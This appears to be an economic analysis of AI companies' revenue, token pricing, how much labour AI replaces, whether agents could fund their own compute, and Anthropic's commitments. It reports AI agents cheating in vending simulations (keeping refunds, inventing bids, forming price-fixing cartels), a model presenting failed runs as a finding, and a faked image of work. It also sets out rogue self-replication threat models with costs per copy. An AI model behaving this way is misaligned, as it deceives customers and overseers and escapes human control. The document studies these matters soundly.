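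Quarterly revenue is a safer measure than the annualised figures companies often quote. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

### How quickly models lose their earning power

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Sevilla and colleagues compare models like these to infrastructure that loses its value very fast. The owner has to earn back a model's cost before a newer one, its own or a competitor's, makes it obsolete.

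Anthropic's customers move to new models just as quickly. Models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO*). Anthropic encourages customers to move by pricing new models at or below the old ones. Without a new model, many of them might have stayed with the old one for a while, so the revenue share doesn't prove that the older models would have become worthless.

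How long they would have stayed makes a large difference to what a model is worth. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. If a model's monthly profit shrank by half over every period of length h, the total over its life would be:

lifetime profit = first month's profit × h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × h × first month's profit

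GPT-5's gross profit was around $500 million a month. If that profit had halved every six months, it would have totaled $4.3 billion, less than the $5 billion spent on the research that preceded the model. If it had halved every twelve months, the total would have been $8.7 billion. A growing market would raise both totals.

PitchBook argues that customers are slower to leave than benchmark scores suggest, because they have built their own systems around a particular model. Lorica is less confident, noting that many of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a long contract to end. The third quarter of 2026 gives Lorica's view some support, as Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% from 144% in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to several Claude models that users disliked and to OpenAI's strong GPT-6 Astra,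 although a seasonal lull may also have contributed. Even with a few months of weaker models, sales grew extremely fast.

### How rivals pass the gains to customers

Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $4 on the compute to produce them. A better method halves the compute cost to $2. If no competitor can match the model, the developer can keep the price at $10 and raise its surplus from $6 to $8. If a competitor has found a similar method, it can win customers by charging $8, and the developer may have to follow. Several rounds of price cuts would bring the price close to $2, and customers would receive most of the benefit of the research.

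BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* predicts price competition where one model can easily replace another, as in many chatbots and summarising tools. It predicts much less where a customer depends on fine-tuned models, special hardware or a support contract. A shortage of compute also keeps prices up, because a rival without spare chips can't serve the customers it would win by undercutting.

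Price competition has already reduced Anthropic's revenue. According to the filing, as Nolan reports, price cuts on new versions of its models and discounts in contracts took about $600 million from revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion if customers had used the models just as much at the higher prices. But they might have used them less, and the lower prices made up for the lost revenue if they caused at least a tenth of the growth in usage.

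### When cheaper tokens raise revenue

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity e is constant:

usage ∝ price^(−e)

revenue = price × usage ∝ price^(1 − e)

Cheaper tokens therefore raise revenue if e is greater than 1 and reduce it if e is less than 1. This is what happens when the price halves:

| Elasticity | Usage | Revenue |
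|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Falls 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | Rises 41% |
| 2 | 4 times as high | Doubles |

Higher revenue can still mean lower profit, because the extra usage needs extra compute. Suppose the elasticity is 2 for the developer that charges $10 for tokens that cost it $4. If it halves the price, it sells four times as much. Revenue rises from $10 to $20, but compute rises from $4 to $16, so the surplus falls from $6 to $4. If a better method has also halved the compute per token, compute costs only $8 and the surplus doubles to $12. If the developer can't get more chips, then without that method it can't serve the extra demand, and halving the price halves its revenue.

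The elasticity also sets the most profitable price. For a single seller with a constant elasticity above 1, it is:

price / cost per token = e / (e − 1)

With an elasticity of 2, the seller should charge twice the cost of serving, or $2 of revenue per dollar of inference compute. With an elasticity of 5, it should charge only 1.25 times the cost. A company with close rivals faces an elasticity nearer to 5, because even a small price cut can attract their customers. If the rivals match the cut, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when each priced its new top model 20% below its last, no company gains customers from the others. After a 20% cut, total usage has to rise by 25% to keep revenue the same.

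Anthropic's accounts are not enough to calculate the elasticity. The $600 million of cuts lowered prices by an average of about 3.4%, while usage valued at the old prices grew by 52%. Dividing the usage growth by the price reduction would give an elasticity of 15, which is far too high because most of that growth would have happened without the cuts. Models improved, new customers arrived, and existing ones found more uses. By September, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then.

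Price cuts probably raise demand much more in some kinds of work than in others. Lorica argues that when software becomes cheaper to produce, companies may build more of it, so their spending on coding models can rise as prices fall. An insurer, by contrast, has only as many claims to process as its customers make, so if the price of processing each claim halves, its bill for tokens may halve too.

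This matters for the whole industry because much of its revenue has come from programmers, who may not be typical customers. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) notes that unit costs will keep falling, but customers' total spending has to keep rising for AI companies to become profitable. In work like claims processing, where cheaper tokens bring little extra usage, an AI company can increase its revenue only by winning more customers or taking on tasks its models couldn't do before.

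## How much human labour can a dollar of AI replace?

A company that could give a task to either a person or an AI model won't pay more for the model than it saves on the person. It usually has to pay someone to check the model's work and correct the failures, and some mistakes will get past the check. The most it will pay for the model is therefore:

maximum price = cost of a person doing the task − checking − expected cost of correction − expected loss from missed mistakes

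### A worked example

Suppose an analyst who costs $60 an hour takes seven hours to write a report, so each report costs $420. A model writes an acceptable one 75% of the time. A senior colleague who costs $80 an hour spends an hour checking each report and catches nine out of ten bad ones, which the analyst then rewrites from scratch. Each bad report that reaches a client costs the company $2,000.

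$420 − $80 − (22.5% × $420) − (2.5% × $2,000) = $195.50

If the model costs $17 per report, the same as the 200-step agent task on Fable 5.2, the company saves $178.50 per report. It still spends an average of $174.50 on people's time, ten times as much as on the model. Each dollar of AI replaces about $14 of labour. Halving the price of the model would save another $8.50, while raising its success rate to 90% would save $87.

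| Success rate | Maximum price with checking | Maximum price without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $51 | Below zero |
| 75% | $196 | Below zero |
| 90% | $282 | $220 |
| 99% | $334 | $400 |

Even a $17 model would lose the company money if its success rate were below about 44%. Above about 94%, the colleague's hour of checking costs more than it saves, so the company should stop checking. If a missed mistake cost $20,000 instead, that threshold would rise to 99.5%.

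A better model is worth paying more for only if its extra successes are worth the difference in price. In this example each percentage point of success rate is worth $5.78, so a model that costs $10 more per report has to succeed about two points more often. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) similarly argues that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks.

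### Can models produce work that a client would accept?

The 75% success rate is close to the best result that OpenAI had published by February 2026 on GDPval, its test of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment that meets international health standards.

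*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks that each take a professional about seven hours. Expert graders compare the model's work with the professional's and say which they prefer. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. Newer models probably do better.

Still, this evidence doesn't show that a company could hand 74% of its office work to AI. Each task comes with all the necessary information in one clear request, while an employee often has to find out what a client wants. A preference also doesn't measure how bad the losing work is. Some of the remaining 26% might need only a small correction, and some might contain a mistake that costs far more than the report.

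Models do much worse on complete freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected work that clients had already bought on Upwork, such as product animations and floor plans. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, it has 240 projects in 23 fields. On average a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $600, or about $21 an hour. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the model's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

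The best model passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better test conditions probably contributed to the rise. The first models had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, while the latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work.

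The organisers also capped the AI spending on each project. Dividing the cap by the pass rate gives an upper limit on what the AI work cost per acceptable project:

| Model | Pass rate | Spending cap per project | Maximum AI cost per acceptable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |

The real costs were lower, because most attempts finished below the cap. But a client who tried Fable 5 on every project, and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, would save only $95 in freelance fees per project on average, and that would have to cover both running the model and checking its work. Trying the model only on suitable projects would be far more profitable, though the client couldn't pick them by length, because models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They finished some digital art in minutes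 but couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly.

Checking this kind of work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models' work matched those of human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

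*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but their output on every task would have needed revision or been unusable. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time and the staff now partly automate it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that those newer models didn't meet the employee standard either.

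### How much time does AI save a worker?

Many companies use AI to help employees rather than to work alone, so the benefit is the employee time it saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth about $430, so Fable 5 could cost about $430 more than Opus 4.6 on this task and still break even. The pilot had no group working without AI, and it tested only one task, whose result a computer could measure.

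Trials that compare AI with no AI have become difficult to run. In METR's first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models.

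METR (2026) reported on a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time per task with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit. Many developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and lower pay also made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to record. The trial is therefore good reason not to apply the old slowdown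 to current tools, but it doesn't establish how large the speed-up is.

Even a large speed-up in writing code may not produce much more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 companies from 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents led to 30% more lines of code, but the number of issues resolved rose only slightly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more of the code back.

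A simple model shows why the two figures can differ so much. If coding takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it k times as fast, and people spend the time they save on the other stages, then:

increase in output = 1 / (1 − s + s/k) − 1

If coding is a third of the work and becomes 1.3 times as fast, output rises by 8%. If coding took no time, output would rise by 50%. The gain is smaller if the extra code makes reviewing slower, as Chen and Stratton found. Their estimates are averages for whole companies, including employees who rarely used the tools, so teams that rely on agents may gain more.

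The tests and trials give such different answers mainly because they measure different parts of the calculation. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index estimate how often a model succeeds working alone, but GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which models do well, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards visual and audio work. METR's trials include the time people spend instructing the model and correcting its mistakes. Chen and Stratton also count delays to the coder's colleagues. A model could win most GDPval comparisons and still add little to a company's output if the company's employees were already waiting for their work to be reviewed.

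### A large software rewrite

AI can make a much larger difference to some software projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it converted Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Willison (2026) gives an estimated model cost of $165,000, or $15,000 a day, which is perhaps 15 times the engineer's pay. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a version of Fable 5 that wasn't yet on sale, so an ordinary customer could not have done the same at the time.

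The saving depends on what the work would have cost without AI. If five engineers, each paid $250,000 a year, would have needed one to two years, their pay would have come to $1.25–2.5 million, and each dollar of AI would have replaced about $7.50–15 of labour. If they would have needed only three months, each dollar would have replaced less than $2 of labour.

People still had to decide whether the rewrite was worth doing and how to do it. Sumner was tired of worrying about crashes and thought Rust would prevent many of them. The work involved trial runs, a carefully designed sequence of steps for the agents, and reviews to find faults in the new code. A rewrite also suits AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and a computer can compare the two. For a new product, someone has to work out what customers want before anyone can test whether the code provides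 it.

A cheap rewrite doesn't always replace labour, either. If a company would never have paid five engineers to spend two years on the rewrite, the company has gained a better program, but AI hasn't replaced anyone's work. The company would pay at most what the better program is worth, which could be much less than $2.5 million.

### How quickly do companies adopt AI?

AI developers can earn money from a capability only after customers use it. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported that 40% of nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consultancy Bain said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' concern about AI costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. AI could still have been a good investment for that 40%. For example, a company with costs of $1 billion that spends $10 million on AI and cuts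 those costs by 5% saves $40 million after paying for the AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies changed how they test drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags especially far behind invention where safety is critical. One reason, as the worked example shows, is that when mistakes cost more, a model must be much more reliable before a company can stop checking its work.

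Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. Similarly, the models Epoch AI tested did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement.

Revenue has nevertheless grown much faster than we might expect from this argument. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, including a 47% rise in the quarter after the Bain survey. Companies can start paying for AI quickly when it fits into existing jobs. A programmer can begin using a coding agent within a day, but an insurer that wants AI to settle claims may have to rewrite its procedures, connect old databases and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

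Customers can also spend more on AI than it saves them while they experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI together brought in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If each dollar had replaced $14 of labour, as in the worked example, customers would have been saving labour worth about $1.5 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what all US employers spend on pay and benefits. Job losses on that scale would be hard to miss, even spread across the world. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment at companies that adopted agents, and their data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Much of the spending has probably paid for extra output, new projects or experiments that saved nothing.

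Freelance work shows clearer signs of replacement, perhaps because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. The Chinese analysis *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that Upwork's managers said AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Clients can often do these jobs, such as translating a document or designing a poster, with a chatbot and check the results themselves. Postings for entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but postings across the platform also fell, by 19.1%, so AI's effect on beginners can't account for all of the drop.

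A more careful estimate, by Siddiq and Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, is much smaller. They studied 2.3 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to March 2026 and, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), found that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' qualifications and past ratings also became worse predictors of who would get a job, while the hourly rate they asked for became a better one. AI can therefore lower what clients are willing to pay even when they keep hiring people, which also lowers the most they would pay for a model to do the same work.

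Some of the money has moved to other freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while average pay per contract fell 13%. Total spending on them therefore rose about 65%.

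## Could an AI system pay for its own compute?

An AI agent that takes on paid work could in principle spend its earnings on the compute it runs on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for an agent to fund itself over any period, such as an hour or a week:

expected income ≥ inference + tools + hosting + payment fees + failed attempts

If the agent sells goods, only what remains after it pays for stock, rent and wages counts as income here. An agent whose income only just covers its compute can keep running but can't buy more. Bankless describes an open-source agent, Automaton, that has to pay for its compute to keep running. It cuts its spending when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero.

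### The sum at current prices

In the 200-step programming task, an agent writes 100,000 tokens, which takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second. Running tests might bring the whole task to an hour, so the table treats the cost of the task as an hourly cost and adds an assumed $1 an hour for tools and hosting. The DeepSeek rows use a server with eight B200s at $9.50 an hour each.

| Model | Inference per hour | Total per hour | Price needed per job if one attempt in four earns money |
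|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $16.86 | $17.86 | $71 |
| Opus 5.5 | $12.77 | $13.77 | $55 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $6.38 | $7.38 | $30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, one agent | $76.00 | $77.00 | $308 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 10 agents sharing | $7.60 | $8.60 | $34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 40 agents sharing | $1.90 | $2.90 | $12 |

A single agent that rents its own server pays far more than an API customer because it leaves most of the server idle. The server could support at most about forty agents at the highest speed SemiAnalysis measured, and that test used better-connected chips, so the last row is probably optimistic. Smaller models can be cheaper still. Qu and colleagues cite the developer's figure of about $1 an hour to run MiniMax M2.5.

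These costs are low compared with professional wages. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 220 GDPval tasks. The average task cost $1.92 in compute and produced work that they valued at $74.19, almost 39 times as much. Nobody bought the work. The researchers valued it at what an expert's time would have cost, and counted it whenever an AI judge rated it at least as good as the expert's version. The judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 tasks used to check it.

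Margins are much thinner on complete freelance projects. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could expect to earn about $95 per attempt, so it would have to spend well below the test's $150 limit to cover its costs. It would also need clients who kept sending it work after it failed five projects out of six.

Agents are poor at forecasting their own costs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked coding agents to predict how many tokens a task would take, and they consistently guessed too low. An agent that used such predictions to set fixed prices would tend to win the jobs it had underpriced and lose money on them.

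### Simulated businesses

Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, tests whether agents can run a business over a long period. An agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year, choosing products, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries can fail and customers can demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

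| Model | Average final balance | Share of a strong human strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | $6,144 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |

The last column compares each balance with the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a skilled person could make. Opus 5 set its record in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a contest between several machines, so Opus 5's score may not be strictly comparable with the others.

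Weaker models lost money by paying dishonest suppliers in advance or by paying too much for ordinary stock. Stronger models made some of their money by cheating. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. Opus 5 invented rival bids when negotiating with suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A real business that did this might lose customers or face legal action, so these scores probably overstate what it would earn.

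The simulation charges agents for inference. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the charge as $100 per million output tokens and the usual output as 60–100 million tokens per run, which comes to $6,000–10,000 a year. The same output from Opus 5.5 would cost $1,200–2,000 at list price. If the final balances are net of this charge, the best agents already pay for their own compute in the simulation.

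One vending machine still couldn't pay for an agent that worked around the clock. Even $63,000 a year is only $7.19 for each hour of the year, about half the hourly cost of Opus 5.5 in the first table. Opus 5's gain of $10,682 would pay for a little over two hours of work a day.

### Businesses with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a modified Claude 3.7 Sonnet called Claudius ran a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. But according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it lost money over time, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to hire.

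The Decoder reports that the business became profitable in the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 with better tools, though people could still manipulate the agent. Andon Labs had less success elsewhere at first. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies, none of which made a meaningful profit even with regular human help. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, thought the machine at Anthropic was doing about as well as people could.

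Customers outside the AI industry were less forgiving. An agent running a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters had also persuaded it to give away its stock.

Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, with a budget of $21,000. Within about a month, Mona had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales (Landymore 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of the money went on setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context, which made Mona forget earlier orders.

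By November, the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona was making fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten sales at an assumed $8 each would bring in $80, which would pay for about six hours of Opus 5.5 if the ingredients and staff were free.

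A San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an AI that runs on Claude, has done no better. Luna started with $100,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found in September that the balance had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of tokens. Luna sold board games, soap dispensers and random paperbacks, and customers had to talk to it on a telephone to pay. Many shops run by people also lose money in their first months, though they don't have Luna's token bill, and Andon Labs had no similar shop run by a person for comparison.

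Agents that work online don't have to pay for rent or shop staff, but they have trouble finding customers. The blog samiopenlife describes an agent that spent $2,370 on inference in 79 days and earned $50, or about 2 cents per dollar. Some platforms suspended its accounts, and another rejected all its bids. In Build or Die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*, each agent started with a balance and had to earn enough to pay for its model. One advertised a data service at a cent per request and sold 49 requests in 26 days, all to other agents, which comes to 49 cents. Build or Die (2026) lists others that ran out of money after earning two cents or nothing.

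The best online result that Qu and colleagues cite is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If it ran continuously, it earned about $1.19 an hour, enough to cover the cost of running MiniMax M2.5 but not any of the models in the first table. All of these online results were reported by the people who ran the agents, who may be more likely to publicise successes than failures.

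### How many copies could support themselves?

An agent that earned more than it cost could use the surplus to run copies of itself. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined how far this could go if the system had no human owner. Its main example of income was email fraud against businesses. METR calculated that 5% of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and found no decisive barrier to a population of agents that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

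At 2026 prices, the number of copies that a given income can support is:

copies = annual income / (hourly cost per copy × 8,760)

An income of $200 million a year would pay for about 1,700 copies on Opus 5.5, or 7,900 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at the lowest cost in the table. The DeepSeek copies would need about 1,600 B200s, or 0.01% of the 16 million AI chips that J.P. Morgan expected suppliers to ship in 2026. A million DeepSeek copies would need 200,000 B200s and cost about $25 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Demand on that scale would probably also push up chip rents.

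Income is also likely to grow more slowly than the number of copies, because they compete for the same customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a single agent in some market could earn $50 an hour, and that with N agents each earns $50/√N. At a cost of $2.90 an hour, the market could support:

N = (50 / 2.90)² ≈ 300 agents

If the cost of running an agent doubled, the market could support only 75 agents. These totals include agents run by legitimate companies, so if companies already had 300 agents in this market, a newcomer with the same costs would earn no surplus.

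Access to the financial system could be a tighter limit than price or demand. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the separate skills a system would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. The models tested, which are now old, were good at using the websites of companies that rent out compute. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but they always failed a simulated version of the identity checks that banks use. AISI expected later models to do better. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system could earn a steady income, because AISI tested each skill separately and mostly used simulated services.

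### Would competition remove the profit?

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so work that pays an agent well should attract more agents. As with token prices, undercutting would push the price of an hour's work down towards its cost of $2.90. If chips were scarce, higher chip rental prices would absorb the profit instead. Either way, the agent would earn just enough to keep running. An agent that shared a server with only nine others would cost $8.60 an hour to run, so it would lose money at the price that larger operators could charge.

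*Joules-to-GDP* shows how the value of AI work depends on the alternative. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who also used AI, its net value per unit of energy fell by 70%. Its energy use and costs didn't change, so its net value fell from about $72 to about $22 per task. A customer who could run GLM 5.2 for the same $1.92 would have no reason to pay another agent much more than that.

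Sellers can try to avoid price competition by agreeing not to undercut each other. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a simulated contest in which all the agents bought drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Agreements were more common in some of Andon Labs' other simulations. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and it would be hard to maintain in a market that anyone could enter by renting a server.

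However, Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could fund itself by making a profit in one narrow field, or only now and then. Because competition takes time, an agent that found a new kind of work early might earn a surplus for months before others copied it. But the agents in the online tests mostly failed because nobody hired them, and established companies have an advantage in getting hired because customers know them and can demand refunds.

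Fraud and theft change the calculation because rivals can't reduce the income by undercutting prices. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated break-ins, a thief with the same success rate would break even by stealing an average of $168 per attack. Real networks have defenders, unlike the test, and banks can sometimes freeze stolen money. Stealing compute would remove the largest cost. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue could drift towards crime if crime paid better, and the cheating in Vending-Bench makes this plausible. Competition would still have some effect, because human criminals can use the same models against the same victims, and the victims can use them for defence.

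An agent with much greater ability than its rivals could make a large profit legally. Suppose ordinary agents succeed at a job on 10% of attempts and a better one on 50%, and each attempt takes an hour and costs $2.90. The ordinary agents have to charge $29 per success to break even. At that price the better agent would earn an average of $14.50 an hour, enough to pay for itself and four more copies. It would keep this advantage only until others could run an equally good model, and PitchBook estimates that leading models lose half of their lead in six to twelve months.

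## Why does the cycle depend on outside investment?

An AI agent that pays for compute out of its own earnings can grow only as fast as its surplus allows. The leading developers have grown much faster than their own surpluses would allow, because investors and lenders pay for compute long before customers do.

### How a profitable company can run short of cash

A developer that wants twice as much compute next year has to arrange it now, and suppliers often ask for some of the money in advance. Suppose compute takes a share c of a developer's revenue, its profit margin is m, and it pays a share d of each year's compute bill a year early. If revenue and compute both grow at a rate g, each early payment is larger than the last, and the increase comes out of the current year's cash:

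cash left over = revenue × (m − d × c × g)

The developer can therefore pay for its own growth only up to this rate:

maximum growth rate = m / (d × c)

For a company with a 10% margin that spends 60% of its revenue on compute, the limits are:

| Share of compute paid for a year early | Fastest growth without outside money |
|---|---|
| 10% | 167% a year |
| 20% | 83% a year |
| 50% | 33% a year |
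| 100% | 17% a year |

A company that buys its own chips is worse off than the company in the bottom row, because it pays for several years of compute at once. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 1,100% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the company in the 20% row would need about $1.25 of outside money for every dollar of revenue, despite being profitable.

Suppliers also want long contracts that they can borrow against, whether or not they ask for money early. The developer therefore promises years of payments, relying on a revenue forecast.

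### Anthropic's commitments

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the schedule from the company's filing:

| Period | Amount due |
|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| The rest of the period to the end of 2030 | About $378 billion |
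| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion |

Anthropic's compute commitments are still growing. Rijo reports that the part owed to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. By 10 November the total had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion under contracts that don't fix an amount.

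Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter. Without further growth, the first year's payments would take all of it. Later payments average $116 billion a year through the end of 2030.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is in contracts that include a right to terminate or that won't begin until certain conditions are met. Anthropic would find it much harder to get out of the other $682 billion. Some of its contracts are take-or-pay, so it owes the money even if it doesn't use the chips.

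Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

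Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash and other funds it could use quickly before it listed on the stock market. That would cover about 20 months of the commitments even if the company had no revenue, though it would also have to pay its staff.

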